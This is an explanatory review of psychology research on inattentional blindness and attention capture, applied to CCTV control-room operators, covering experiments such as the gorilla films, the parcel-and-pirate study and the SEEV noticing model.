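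Nartker and colleagues accepted the point about individuals. They added "as a group" to several of their claims and deleted a sentence saying that "the inattentionally blind can see after all". But they rejected the corrected rates because these assume that each person either saw the object or did not. Suppose somebody asked which side a faint patch is on answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. They might see it perfectly on 40 per cent of trials and guess on the rest, or they might get some noisy information on every trial. Signal detection theory assumes noisy information on every trial, and it has a very good record in experiments on vision. In their view, inattention weakens perception by degrees, so counting the people who "saw" the object misdescribes what happened.

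In Experiment 3, people also rated their confidence, which provides some evidence on this. Among those who said they had noticed nothing, people with no confidence in that answer chose the correct side 66 per cent of the time, and those with a little confidence 59 per cent. This fits a graded account. But people who were fairly confident were right only 49 per cent of the time, and those who were highly confident 56 per cent, which is odd if awareness fades smoothly.

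The people who were highly confident they had seen nothing matter most, because they are the least likely to have withheld a doubt. Only 204 people were in this group, and 115 of them were correct, 13 more than expected from guessing. The reviewer suspected that some had misread the scale, because 18 of them were also highly confident about which side the line had been on, and 14 of those were right. Nartker and colleagues answered that someone can be sure they saw nothing and also sure that anything there would have been on the left. They added that few people seem to have misread the scale, since only 28 of the 2,677 who were highly confident of having noticed something gave the lowest confidence rating for its side. They also say that the group stayed above chance without the 18. But that leaves 101 correct answers out of 186, eight more than expected from guessing, which is weak evidence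 that people who are certain they saw nothing really saw something.

The psychologist Michael Cohen, another reviewer, complained that the paper misrepresented his field, and listed 18 studies, including the gorilla experiment, that had asked more than one yes-or-no question. Nartker and colleagues replied that most of the extra questions were also yes-or-no questions, and that people may not like to take back an earlier "no". Some studies used the extra questions to count more people as blind, adding those who said they had noticed the object but could not describe it. The point about cautious answers is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the 18 studies got a badly wrong answer. Reluctance to take back an answer also doesn't easily explain why some viewers refused to believe in the gorilla until they saw the tape again.

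Some people may also have seen the red line but not considered it "unusual", since lines are common in psychology experiments. That could explain part of the results in the first three experiments, but in the last two, people were asked only whether something new had appeared, and those who said no still did slightly better than chance on shape. Another weakness is that none of the experiments ended, as Mack and Rock's did, with a trial in which people ignored the primary task and looked for the extra object. The researchers left this trial out because studies often use it to exclude people, which they think would have favoured their own conclusion. Probably few people would have missed a bright orange shape that was visible for five seconds if they had been looking for it, but this is less certain for the red line.

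Even if everyone accepted the results, they would not settle whether people were conscious of the object. Cohen asked whether the correct guesses might come from processing that never reached awareness. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain deny seeing an object but can still guess where it is. Nartker and colleagues think faint conscious vision more likely explains their results, but they call this claim tentative and secondary.

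The dispute also affects brain research. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) used a video game in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* to study how the brain's response to a stimulus differs depending on whether people are aware of it. If some people who deny noticing an object are faintly aware of it, studies that group people by whether they report noticing it are comparing clear awareness with a mixture of faint awareness and none.

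### Whether people see the object and forget it

Jeremy Wolfe proposed that people see the object and then forget it, which he called "inattentional amnesia". This is hard to test, because asking people while the object is still visible tells them to expect something. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* describes how Emily Ward and Brian Scholl tried to avoid this problem by producing inattentional blindness repeatedly in the same people. Observers had to report anything unexpected immediately, even while it was still on the screen. Some still failed to report an obvious object when it was not the kind they had come to expect, although they had hardly any time to forget it. However, people who noticed something also had to describe it, and Nartker and colleagues suspect that this made them more cautious about saying they had noticed something.

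In *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) had observers track some items on a screen, and in half of 300 trials a test item appeared briefly among them. Each condition had 30 observers, and each observer gave hundreds of answers, so he did not have to pool single answers from different people as if they came from one observer. The observers knew that test items were common, so they should have reported nearly all of them if people miss things only because they don't expect them. They did not, and Rensink concluded that the misses came from a lack of attention.

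Rensink used test items that were also cues, such as arrows, that could direct the observer's attention. If observers had seen a cue normally and then forgotten it, the cue should have affected them as much as one they reported. Instead, observers seemed to take longer to extract the elements of a figure when they did not report seeing it, and Rensink concluded that the misses were mostly failures of perception rather than memory.

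This is good evidence against forgetting as the main explanation, although it comes from a conference abstract that gives no miss rates. It is weaker evidence against faint awareness, because a cue that somebody saw only dimly might also take longer to work. The objects were also not really unexpected, so Rensink uses "inattentional blindness" more broadly than most researchers do. Nartker and colleagues agree that forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, since their participants could still report something about the object afterwards. Overall, the evidence suggests that inattention usually leaves people with little or no usable perception of the object, and that caution keeps them from reporting some of what they do perceive.

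### What an operator might still know

If an operator raises no alarm during an attack, nobody comes to help, whether the operator had a faint impression of it or none at all. The distinction matters only if somebody can draw out that impression in time. An operator who would have said no to "Did you see anything?" might give a useful answer to a supervisor who asks "Was anyone on the left-hand platform?"

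This is an inference from experiments with lines and simple shapes, not a result from operators watching surveillance video. Suppose 100 operators fail to notice somebody crossing the screen, and a supervisor asks each of them whether the person's coat was orange or green. If they all guessed, 50 would be expected to answer correctly. That number would rise only to 52 or 53 if they did as well as the people in Experiment 5, so any one operator's answer would be weak evidence for an investigator.

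The supervisor would also need to know what to ask. The researchers could ask about a red line because they had put it there, but a supervisor would need some other sign that something had happened, such as a call from the station. An operator might also notice an object's colour or shape without recognising what it is. Nartker and colleagues suggest that someone who misses a gorilla may have seen it only as a smudge. An operator who saw a knife that way would have no obvious reason to call the police.

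## When a new or unexpected object draws attention

In the gorilla experiment, 54 per cent of viewers noticed the unexpected figure even though they were busy counting and had no warning of it. Psychologists use the term "attention capture" when an object draws the attention of someone who was not looking for it, and they have argued since the early 1990s about what causes it. The cause matters in control rooms because operators cannot search for every kind of trouble and have to rely partly on noticing trouble they were not looking for.

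Most experiments on capture measure where attention goes. If an irrelevant object slows people's search, it has probably drawn their attention. Eye trackers show where people look first, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up the N2pc, a brain signal that is stronger on the side opposite the attended object. None of these measures shows that people consciously noticed the object. Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues (2021), in *Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate*, cite conflicting evidence on whether people know when a distractor has captured their attention.

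The tasks also differ. Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023) point out in *The visible gorilla* that people in capture experiments usually do many trials and have no other task competing for their attention. In an inattentional blindness experiment, a single unexpected object appears while the viewer is busy with a demanding counting task. An object that reliably draws attention during a search for letters may therefore still go unreported when someone is tracking a shoplifter on video.

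### Sudden appearances and odd ones out

In 1984 Steven Yantis and John Jonides found that people searching through letters give priority to one that has just appeared. Their displays began with several figure-of-eight shapes. Parts of each shape then vanished to leave a letter, just as a new letter appeared in an empty space. When the new letter was the target, each extra letter on the screen added less than 8 milliseconds to the search. Extra letters slowed the search more when the target was one of the old letters. This suggests that people checked the new letter first.

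Franconeri, Simons and Junge (2004) found that some moving or changing objects captured attention even after they tried to remove task incentives that might have made people ready for sudden appearances. Neo and Chua, in *Capturing focused attention*, note that a sudden appearance almost always captures attention when people are searching broadly, but may fail to if a cue has already directed their attention elsewhere. If this holds for video, somebody stepping into view is more likely to draw the attention of an operator glancing around the wall of screens than of one concentrating on a suspect.

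Jan Theeuwes proposed a more general rule, that attention goes first to whatever differs most from its surroundings. He asked people to find the one shape that differed from the rest, such as a circle among diamonds, and report the angle of a line inside it. On some trials, one of the other shapes was a different colour. Although this shape was never the target, people took longer to answer on those trials. Hickey, McDonald and Theeuwes (2006) report that most studies with versions of this task have found the same delay. In Theeuwes's original theory, people could restrict the area they attended to, but their intentions did not affect where attention went first within that area.

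### Capture by what the observer is looking for

Charles Folk, Roger Remington and James Johnston reached almost the opposite conclusion in 1992. In their experiments, a cue flashed at one of several positions just before the target appeared, but it gave no information about where the target would be. When people were looking for a red target, a red cue drew their attention anyway, and they responded faster if the target appeared in the same place. A cue that only appeared suddenly had no such effect. When people were looking for a target that appeared suddenly, the sudden cue drew their attention and the red cue did not.

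Folk and his colleagues concluded that an object captures attention only if it matches the observer's attentional set. The capture is involuntary. For example, an operator looking for a missing child in a red coat might involuntarily look at every red coat, including those on adults.

This theory could also explain Theeuwes's results. Someone asked to find the odd shape may look for anything odd, so the odd colour also matches their attentional set. In 1994 Bacon and Egeth tested this by mixing several shapes in each display, so that people had to look for one particular shape. The odd colour then caused little or no delay.

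Theeuwes replied that Bacon and Egeth had changed the display as well as the strategy, so that neither the target nor the coloured distractor stood out much among the mixed shapes. In 2004 he added extra circles to their displays, which made the background more uniform. People still had to look for a particular shape, but the coloured distractor again captured their attention.

### Learning to ignore a distractor

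Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck proposed a compromise in which a conspicuous object always produces a signal that competes for attention, but people can learn to suppress it. They tracked people's eyes during a search for a particular shape and found that the first eye movement landed on an oddly coloured distractor less often than on an ordinary one. This held even for the fastest eye movements, which began after about 175 milliseconds and left very little time for attention to shift to the distractor first. When people searched instead for whichever shape differed from the rest, the oddly coloured distractor drew more first eye movements than the ordinary ones.

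This suppression seems to depend on experience. It builds up over several trials with the same colour, and telling people the colour in advance does not produce it. When researchers announced a different distractor colour before each trial, the distractor still captured attention. Telling a new operator to ignore a flashing shop sign might therefore help little at first, although the operator would probably learn to ignore it with experience.

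Theeuwes's laboratory found that when a distractor appeared repeatedly in one location, people became less distracted by it but also found it harder to spot a target there. An operator might similarly learn to disregard a corner of a car park where headlights keep sweeping past, and then be slow to notice a thief there. The experiments did not involve watching video, but the possibility seems worth testing.

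Luck, Gaspelin, Folk, Remington, Theeuwes and their colleagues now agree that sudden appearances and odd ones out automatically produce a signal that will capture attention if the observer has no particular attentional set. They also agree that, under the right conditions, people can prevent odd ones out from capturing their attention.

Researchers still disagree about how conspicuous an object can be before people fail to suppress it. Theeuwes and Wang repeated one of Gaspelin's experiments with four, six or ten shapes on the screen. They found that people suppressed the oddly coloured shape when there were four shapes but not when there were six. With ten, where the odd colour stood out most, it clearly captured attention. Gaspelin and Luck, however, have found suppression with six. Researchers also disagree about whether people can deliberately suppress a distractor in advance, as Folk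 and Remington believe, or can learn to do so only through experience.

Other researchers think the camps agree less than they appear to. Lamy (2021), in *The attentional capture debate*, objected that the joint paper glossed over important differences between the theories, and Eimer (2021) explained his doubts in *Why signal suppression cannot resolve the attentional capture debate*. Still, none of the camps now defends the simplest version of its theory. Neither an operator's intentions nor an object's appearance fully determines what draws the operator's attention.

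### Surprise

All these experiments use the same distractors repeatedly, so we can learn little from them about how people respond to a new object. Gernot Horstmann has studied what happens the first time an unexpected colour appears. In his experiments, people search for a target letter among others of the same colour. After many such trials, the target appears in a new colour without warning. Normally people take longer to search 12 letters than four, but on the surprise trial the number of letters makes little difference. The new colour must have drawn their attention to the target, and they could not have been looking for that colour because they did not expect it.

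After eight experiments, Horstmann (2005), in *Attentional Capture by an Unannounced Color Singleton Depends on Expectation Discrepancy*, concluded that the new colour drew attention because it violated people's expectations, and that being the only item of its colour was not enough. He sees this as complementing Folk's theory, because people need one mechanism for finding what they want and another for checking things they did not foresee.

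Horstmann estimates that a surprising object draws attention about 300 milliseconds later than an object people are looking for. When the new colour marked the target's position 400 milliseconds before the letters appeared, it helped people identify the target, but a lead of 200 milliseconds did not. This delay may explain why Gibson and Jiang (1998), in *Surprise! An Unexpected Color Singleton Does Not Capture Attention in Visual Search*, found that the new colour did not draw attention. Their letters appeared only briefly and at the same moment as the colour. Many of Mack and Rock's displays lasted just 200 milliseconds, which was probably too short for surprise to help their viewers either.

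The gorilla was on screen for several seconds, so people's failure to notice it needs a different explanation. Horstmann points out that its colour, upright posture and walk all fitted the scene. Only its identity was strange, and people probably have to attend to an object before they can recognise it. He thinks that an unexpected colour or shape can draw attention to an object, whereas an unexpected meaning can only hold attention that is already there. If he is right, surprise will not help operators notice many crimes, because a man stealing a bag, for example, looks much like a man picking up his own.

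People can also miss an unexpected change, even a simple one. Horstmann cites an experiment in which about 20 per cent of people missed an unexpected change in the display, a rate similar to some of Mack and Rock's.

A surprise should also lose its effect with repetition, because people come to expect it. Even a rare event can be expected. A driver may find a certain traffic light red on only one approach in ten, but a red light there is still no surprise. *Habituation to abrupt-onset distractors with different spatial occurrence probability* describes evidence that people gradually learn to ignore even sudden appearances. Folk and Remington found that sudden appearances captured attention when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Repeated false alerts might stop drawing attention in the same way.

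Some effects of a broken expectation are more persistent. In *Wouldn’t It Be Nice to Not Fall for It Twice?* (Fuchs-Leitner, Horstmann and Ansorge, 2026), people had to find a target letter shown beside one other letter. The target was always red and the other letter green, or the reverse, until the colours swapped without warning. For people who went through three swaps, each after 50 trials, reaction times averaged 646 milliseconds before a swap, 950 over the three trials after it and 723 over the next three. The third swap appeared to slow people as much as the first.

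That comparison included only 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The swap also turned a helpful colour into a misleading one, and people may have slowed down because they had been using colour to find the target. The result is therefore weak evidence that an irrelevant novelty, such as a new flashing sign, would keep capturing attention. But it suggests that one bad experience may not stop people from relying on a pattern that usually holds.

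Warning people may also have less effect than expected. In Horstmann and Becker (2026), *The Role of Explicit and Implicit Expectations for Attention Capture*, one group heard in advance that a change was coming and another did not. An item in a new colour drew the first looks of both groups about equally, but the warned group moved on from it sooner. Horstmann and Becker think people's expectations come more from doing the task than from what they are told. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

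### Fast-moving objects

Wallisch and colleagues tested whether fast movement could overcome inattentional blindness. They ran three online experiments and analysed answers from 4,493 people. They had excluded about a quarter of their recruits, mostly for counting poorly, already knowing about such experiments or having an attention disorder.

The first experiment used the original gorilla film and three new ones. Among people counting the white team's passes, 63 per cent noticed the gorilla in the original, where it was on screen for 10 seconds. In the new films, 67 per cent noticed a gorilla that crossed in six seconds and 77 per cent noticed one that crossed in two. However, 77 per cent also noticed a gorilla that leapt across in 10 seconds, so how it moved seems to have mattered as well as its speed. In every film, more than 90 per cent of people counting the black team's passes noticed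 the gorilla, which left little room for improvement.

The films differed in other ways, so the researchers replaced the players with moving dots. In the second experiment, 1,242 people counted how often either the black or the white dots crossed a line. Halfway through, a black triangle crossed the screen. When it moved at about the speed of the dots, 21 per cent of those counting white dots noticed it. At eight times that speed, 75 per cent did, even though it was visible for three-quarters of a second rather than six seconds.

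People might have noticed the fast triangle because its speed differed from that of the slow dots, rather than because it was fast. The third experiment, with 2,020 people, therefore included triangles that moved more slowly than the dots. It also varied whether the triangle matched the colour that people were counting.

| Speed of triangle compared with dots | Time on screen | Noticed it when its colour matched the counted dots | Noticed it when its colour did not match |
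|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 13.3 seconds | 40% | 14% |
| One half | 6.7 seconds | 50% | 15% |
| Same | 3.3 seconds | 61% | 9% |
| Twice | 1.7 seconds | 66% | 15% |
| Four times | 0.8 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| Eight times | 0.4 seconds | 73% | 48% |

Unusual slowness did little or nothing to help people notice a triangle, which supports the claim that speed itself matters. Above the speed of the dots, each doubling of the triangle's speed raised the share of people who noticed it by about 11 percentage points. But 52 per cent still missed the fastest triangle when its colour did not match. Fast objects are therefore "noticeable", as the paper's subtitle calls them, only in the sense that people notice them more often than slow ones.

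An earlier paper, *Inattentional blindness is influenced by exposure time not motion speed* (Kreitz, 2015), found no benefit from speed when it compared an object slower than its surroundings with one faster by the same amount. Wallisch and colleagues calculate that the faster object moved only 1.6 times as fast as the other items, and their own results show little benefit below about twice the speed, so the two studies are compatible. Neither shows whether people would notice a fast object among equally fast objects. A runner on a busy pavement resembles the triangle among slow dots, but a speeding car among other fast cars on a motorway may not.

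Three experiments in *Now or never* help to explain why people can notice an object more often when they have less time to see it. Cutting an unexpected object's time on screen by half or more reduced noticing by at most 12.7 percentage points, when the time dropped from 5 seconds to 1.5. Most people who noticed the object did so in the first 1.5 seconds, and they tended to report first seeing it near where it had appeared. Extra time helps somewhat, but much less than it would if people had a fresh chance of noticing the object every second.

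### A model of noticing

None of these theories predicts how often somebody watching a real set of displays will miss something. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model for this, mainly to study pilots. The original version, SEEV, estimates how strongly each part of a cockpit attracts the eyes. It adds up four weighted influences, one of which counts against looking:

A = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

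A is the attraction of a location. S is salience, or how much the location stands out. EF is the effort of moving attention there, which increases with distance. EX is expectancy, or how often the observer expects something to happen there. V is value, the priority of the task the location serves multiplied by the location's relevance to that task. The lower-case letters are weights that set how much each influence counts.

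The extended version, NSEEV or N-SEEV, adds an event for the observer to notice. A simulated eye moves around the displays, making two fixations a second and favouring the places more likely to draw attention. If the eye does not reach the event within 7.5 seconds of its onset, the event counts as missed. Running the simulation many times gives a predicted miss rate.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested the model in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* using 25 studies of pilots in flight simulators. On average, the pilots missed 32 per cent of unexpected events, which included warning lights, severe weather alerts and aircraft on the runway. When the event was outside the window, they missed it half the time if it was the first surprise of the session, and 23 per cent of the time if it came later. They missed 55 per cent of these first surprises when a compelling three-dimensional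 display was showing them where to fly, compared with 33 per cent without one.

The researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each of six conditions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the pilots' actual miss rates. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the actual rates, and four were within seven. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because with only six conditions, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also say that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it best fit both an earlier experiment and the data from these pilots.

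Hodgetts and colleagues suggest using the model to study camera operators, but they point out that its simulated observer detects everything it fixates. This is a bigger problem for studying inattentional blindness, because real observers can look straight at a gorilla on a lung scan and fail to report it. The model is therefore better at predicting when an operator will look at the wrong screen than when they will look at the right one and miss what is there.

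A simplified calculation shows how the terms work in a control room. Suppose an operator has 12 screens and is following a shoplifter on one of them when an intruder climbs a depot fence on another. All the values below are invented for illustration, and every weight is 1. The shoplifter's screen has S = 0.6, EF = 0, EX = 0.9 and V = 0.9, so its attraction is 2.4. Each of the ten remaining screens has an attraction of 0.6. If the chance of looking at a screen is proportional to its attraction, the depot gets the following share of the operator's glances:

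| Situation at the depot (illustrative values) | S | EF | EX | V | Attraction | Share of glances | Chance of no glance in 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, distant screen | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4.5% | 50% |
| Same, but heavy rain hides the intruder's outline | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.3% | 70% |
| Depot picture moved beside the shoplifter's | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 8.7% | 26% |
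| Distant screen, but police have warned of thefts there | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 10.6% | 19% |

In the first row, the attractions of all 12 screens add up to 2.4 + (10 × 0.6) + 0.4 = 8.8, and the depot's share is 0.4 ÷ 8.8, or 4.5 per cent. At two glances a second, the operator makes 15 glances in 7.5 seconds. If the glances are independent, the chance that none lands on the depot is (1 − 0.045)¹⁵, or about 50 per cent.

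These figures are probably too optimistic. The shoplifter's screen gets only 27 per cent of the glances in the first row, and an operator in the middle of a chase would surely look at it more than that. Some operators who glanced at the depot would also fail to notice the intruder. But the sudden movement on the fence might attract the eye more strongly than a salience of 0.2 implies. The model is useful mainly for comparing changes to a control room, and its results depend on values that somebody would have to measure there.

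### New events on surveillance screens

Switching between cameras can remove the signal that would have drawn attention to an event. When a man puts down a suitcase on a platform, an operator watching that camera is likely to notice his movement. An operator who switches to the camera a moment later sees the whole picture change at once, so the suitcase looks like part of the scene. This is change blindness, and making the suitcase more conspicuous would only partly solve it. A recording of the suitcase's arrival would show the operator the movement they missed.

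Even with an uninterrupted view, other movement can hide a change. *The role of unique color changes and singletons in attention capture* (von Mühlenen and Conci, 2016) describes earlier work in which a colour change captured attention as effectively as a new object, provided nothing else on the display was changing. A shopping street at noon does not meet that condition, but an empty warehouse at night does, since an opening door may be the only movement for an hour.

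Crowds also make each person less salient, especially when everyone looks and behaves alike. Shoplifters take advantage of this by acting like ordinary shoppers. Hodgetts and colleagues contrast shoplifting with an explosion, which is sudden, affects a large part of the picture and makes bystanders turn to look. The events most likely to capture an operator's attention are therefore often those that people on the street would report anyway.

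An event that draws an operator's attention to one screen takes it away from the others. Horstmann (2006), in *Latency and duration of the action interruption in surprise*, asked people to tap their fingers rapidly and then showed them new objects without warning. Seventy-eight per cent stopped tapping, for about one second on average. A one-second pause would rarely matter in a control room, but an operator who spots a fight will usually keep watching it, zoom in and call the police. The fight then becomes the primary task, and a pickpocket on the next screen becomes harder to notice.

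## Experiments with surveillance footage, experienced operators and many screens

An operator watching a fight is in much the same position as someone counting basketball passes. But the operator's job is to look for any kind of trouble, so a second incident ought to stand out more than a gorilla does. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested this with staged surveillance footage. They knew of no earlier study that had directly tested inattentional blindness in people monitoring CCTV.

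### The parcel and the pirate

The researchers recruited 88 infantry soldiers on active duty overseas, who regularly monitored CCTV for work, and 88 students and staff at a British university who had never done so. They dropped five people who did not carry out the task, leaving 84 soldiers and 87 civilians.

Each person watched a single screen and imagined being the operator responsible for an outdoor site. They had to describe anything threatening aloud as it happened, as if to a colleague on the ground. In the film, a woman arrived in an alley in daylight with a bicycle, followed by two other women and a man, and they started pushing one another. While the first woman made what looked like a drug deal with two of the others, the third stole her bicycle.

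About 30 seconds into this scene, another woman appears at the back of the alley. In one version she puts a parcel on the ground, stands up, looks straight into the camera and walks off. In the other, the same actress, dressed as a pirate with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder, looks into the camera and leaves. She is in view for nine seconds in both versions. The researchers dressed her in light clothes and the other actors in dark ones, which should have made her harder to notice, as in the gorilla films. However, 20 people who knew what to look for all spotted her, so she was easy enough to see.

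About half of the participants watched a clip of just under two minutes. The others watched for almost 43 minutes, and the only activity before the final scene was 17 people walking through the alley.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 66 per cent of people either did not report the woman or did not describe her correctly. The miss rate was 55 per cent for the parcel and 79 per cent for the pirate. An attentional set would produce this difference, since people looking for security threats should be more likely to notice an abandoned parcel than a pirate.

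| Group | Parcel, 2-minute clip | Parcel, 43-minute clip | Pirate, 2-minute clip | Pirate, 43-minute clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers with monitoring experience | 57% missed | 64% missed | 71% missed | 80% missed |
| Civilians without experience | 59% missed | 41% missed | 73% missed | 91% missed |

Experience made no significant difference, and about two-thirds of each group missed the woman. The soldiers were all men and most of the civilians were women, but male and female civilians did about equally well. Soldiers with more than ten years' experience did not do significantly better than the rest, though there were only 16 of them.

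The experiment rules out the idea that monitoring experience like the soldiers' makes people nearly immune, but it could still have missed a smaller, useful benefit. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 percentage points fewer misses among the soldiers to about 16 points more.

The length of the clip made no significant difference either. Civilians who watched the long clip missed the parcel less often and the pirate more often, but each group had only about 22 people, so these differences may well be due to chance.

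### Noticing someone without recognising them

Some people had noticed the woman but described her wrongly, including one who reported a "man with a saxophone". Näsholm and colleagues therefore scored the answers again, counting any mention of a person in the background as noticing her. They also applied both the original standard and this looser one to recordings of what people had said while watching.

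| Measure | Missed the parcel | Missed the pirate | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, correct description needed | 55% | 79% | 66% |
| Questionnaire, any mention of someone in the background | 24% | 54% | 39% |
| Live speech, correct description needed | 70% | 89% | 80% |
| Live speech, any mention of someone in the background | 54% | 60% | 57% |

The miss rate is therefore from 39 to 80 per cent, depending on what counts as noticing. The right figure depends on the purpose. Control room staff deciding whether to evacuate a station need to know that somebody left a parcel. A vague remark such as "someone walked past at the back" is not enough for that decision, but it could prompt a colleague to replay the recording.

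Fewer people mentioned the woman in their live reports than in the questionnaire. If the main problem were that people saw her and then forgot her, more should have mentioned her live. The result agrees with other evidence that inattentional blindness is mostly a failure of perception rather than memory.

However, the 80 per cent figure probably overstates how many people failed to see the pirate. Participants were busy describing a theft and a drug deal, and they had to report only possible threats. Someone could reasonably decide that a pirate who walks in and out again is not a threat. The researchers point out, though, that about 40 per cent of people mentioned someone in the background as she appeared, so describing the main scene did not make this impossible.

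The parcel's advantage over the pirate is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. It almost disappears when any live mention of a background figure counts as noticing, with miss rates of 54 per cent for the parcel and 60 per cent for the pirate. Relevance may have helped people recognise what the woman was doing more than notice that she was there. People who had watched the parcel version also answered an extra question about whether anything had been left at the scene, which could have jogged their memories.

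Everyone watched a film with an extra person in it, so there is also no false-alarm rate. Without one, nobody can calculate d′ or tell how many of the vaguer answers were guesses. If some people claimed to have seen a background figure because the questions hinted at one, the true miss rate under the generous standard would be above 39 per cent.

### The limits of one staged scene

All 171 people watched the same 50 seconds of action in the same alley. Testing more people on that film would give a more precise miss rate but would reveal little about other places and crimes. Viewers might have had more attention left for the parcel if the main scene had been quieter, and less if it had been more violent.

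The two versions also differed in movement, because the woman with the parcel bent down and the pirate did not. Näsholm and colleagues doubt this matters much, since people noticed the gorilla about as often when it thumped its chest as when it only walked through. But only 12 people watched the video with the chest-thumping gorilla, so this is weak support.

Participants were also role-playing. Nobody would have been hurt if they missed the parcel, and the colleague they were speaking to was fictional. Soldiers guarding their own base might well watch more carefully. On the other hand, the participants had one screen with a sharp colour picture, while real operators often have many screens and worse pictures. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

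The most important limitation may be the soldiers' experience. They had monitored CCTV for five years on average, but for only four to eight hours a month. Using the lower figure, the researchers estimated an average of 250 hours, which is about six working weeks for a full-time operator. The soldiers had also gained this experience in military settings, where the things worth noticing may differ from those in a city alley. The result therefore provides little evidence about someone who has watched the same town centre full-time for ten years.

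The parcel fits the strict definition of inattentional blindness less well than the pirate does, because people were told to report suspicious behaviour and leaving a parcel is a common example of it. The gun on the dashboard in the police study is similar in this respect. For a security manager, though, the parcel is the more worrying result. More than half of the people told to report suspicious behaviour failed to report a clear case of it because a different incident was happening in front of it.

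Other experiments suggest that this happens with other footage too. Pacific Standard's *Why an Invisible Gorilla Is a Security Threat* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people categorising hats in simulated footage missed threats as obvious as someone brandishing a knife.

People also miss changes in surveillance footage, although this is change blindness and needs a different remedy from inattentional blindness. In *CCTV observation*, Graham, Sauer and colleagues showed 147 people a two-minute video of a doctor's waiting room. The picture switched between two cameras every five seconds, and during one switch two men changed places. In one version, a man then stole a phone that a woman had left on a chair. Only 24 per cent of viewers noticed the swap, and an operator who missed it could send the police after the wrong man.

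Graham and colleagues told some viewers to look for a crime and others to look for anything unusual, and gave the rest no particular task. These instructions did not affect how many noticed the swap. Viewers who noticed it had looked longer at the men just before it happened, which would have helped them compare the two views.

### What experience changes

Experience may not reliably help people notice the unexpected or predict violence. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites two studies, one by Tom Troscianko's team, in which people watched single videos and predicted whether the events would turn violent. Untrained observers did as well as trained CCTV operators, perhaps because most people have plenty of practice at recognising an argument that is getting out of hand.

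Experienced operators seem to look at scenes differently from untrained people. In research by Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, which Hodgetts and colleagues review, the operators' eye movements varied less, and they were better at moving their eyes to the parts of a scene that mattered. When something ambiguous happened, such as a person loitering in a car park or outside a nightclub, suspicious behaviour drew the operators' attention more strongly. They also tended to look at the same places as each other.

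Näsholm and colleagues describe a study in which Howard's team asked people to rate how suspicious CCTV footage was. Trained operators agreed with one another more than untrained people did. Howard's team suggested that training teaches operators what to look for.

Operators can agree about which clips are suspicious without being accurate. They may agree because they have all learned to recognise a drug deal, or because they have all learned to distrust young men in hooded sweatshirts. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the ratings with what the people in the footage went on to do. Even when operators' expectations are accurate, if everyone in a room looks at the same suspicious person, they may all miss the same event elsewhere, and adding another experienced operator would help less than it should.

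Experience may matter most when operators choose which camera to watch. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two operators in a police control room in Dundee, one with about ten years' experience and the other with about two. The room showed pictures from around 100 cameras on a wall of 47 monitors. Some monitors showed four cameras at once, and others switched automatically between up to five. Each operator also had a smaller "spot monitor" on the desk that showed one camera of their choice.

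The researchers recorded each operator for 15 minutes during a morning, an afternoon and a night shift. Both operators spent more than 90 per cent of their time looking at the spot monitor. The more experienced operator never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions, although both said they could comfortably see its details from their seats. They chose what to watch according to the time of day. For example, they watched nightclubs closely at night but seldom in the middle of the morning.

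This suggests that the operators coped with too many pictures to watch by predicting where trouble would occur. In the terms of the SEEV model, expectancy largely determined where they looked. The strategy works well when crime follows a pattern, but leaves unlikely places almost unwatched. Operators watching nightclubs would probably have missed a break-in at a quiet office block because they were looking at the wrong screen.

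This evidence is limited to 90 minutes of recordings from two people. The more experienced operator had trained the other, so their shared habits may be peculiar to them. They might also have noticed sudden movements on the wall out of the corner of an eye. Still, the recordings cast doubt on the idea that somebody is watching every picture on a wall of 47 monitors.

### The cost of more screens

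In 1973 the psychologists Tickner and Poulton asked people to watch pictures from several prison cameras at once and report suspicious events. According to Stainer and colleagues, they detected 83 per cent of the events with four monitors and 84 per cent with nine, but 64 per cent with 16, so the miss rate more than doubled between nine and 16 monitors.

A lower detection rate doesn't always mean that an operator catches fewer events in total. Suppose, for illustration, that one event occurs on each screen and that operators detect the same shares as in the prison experiment:

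| Screens watched by one operator | Share of events detected | Events detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 of 4 |
| 9 | 84% | 7.6 of 9 |
| 16 | 64% | 10.2 of 16 |

One operator would catch more events with 16 screens than with nine, despite missing a larger share of them. Displaying the other seven cameras is therefore worthwhile if nobody would otherwise watch them. But two operators with eight screens each would catch about 13 of the 16 events if they performed as well as people did with nine. The experiment therefore supports hiring a second operator more than it supports switching off screens.

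This calculation assumes that all events are equally important and equally easy to see. It also leaves out the fact that an operator dealing with one of ten incidents has less time to watch for the others.

Hodgetts and colleagues cite two other experiments as evidence that performance already declines when people have to monitor four scenes at once. One, by van Voorthuijsen's team, used incidents that actors had staged in public places. In the other, people had to detect animals in briefly flashed photographs, and they took longer as the number of photographs rose from one to two and then four. These findings don't contradict the prison experiment, which could not have shown a decline between one and four monitors because its smallest display had four.

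Operators seem to prefer watching small numbers of screens. In interviews from 1998 that Stainer and colleagues cite, half of the operators said they felt comfortable watching up to four screens, and 82 per cent were confident about watching no more than 16.

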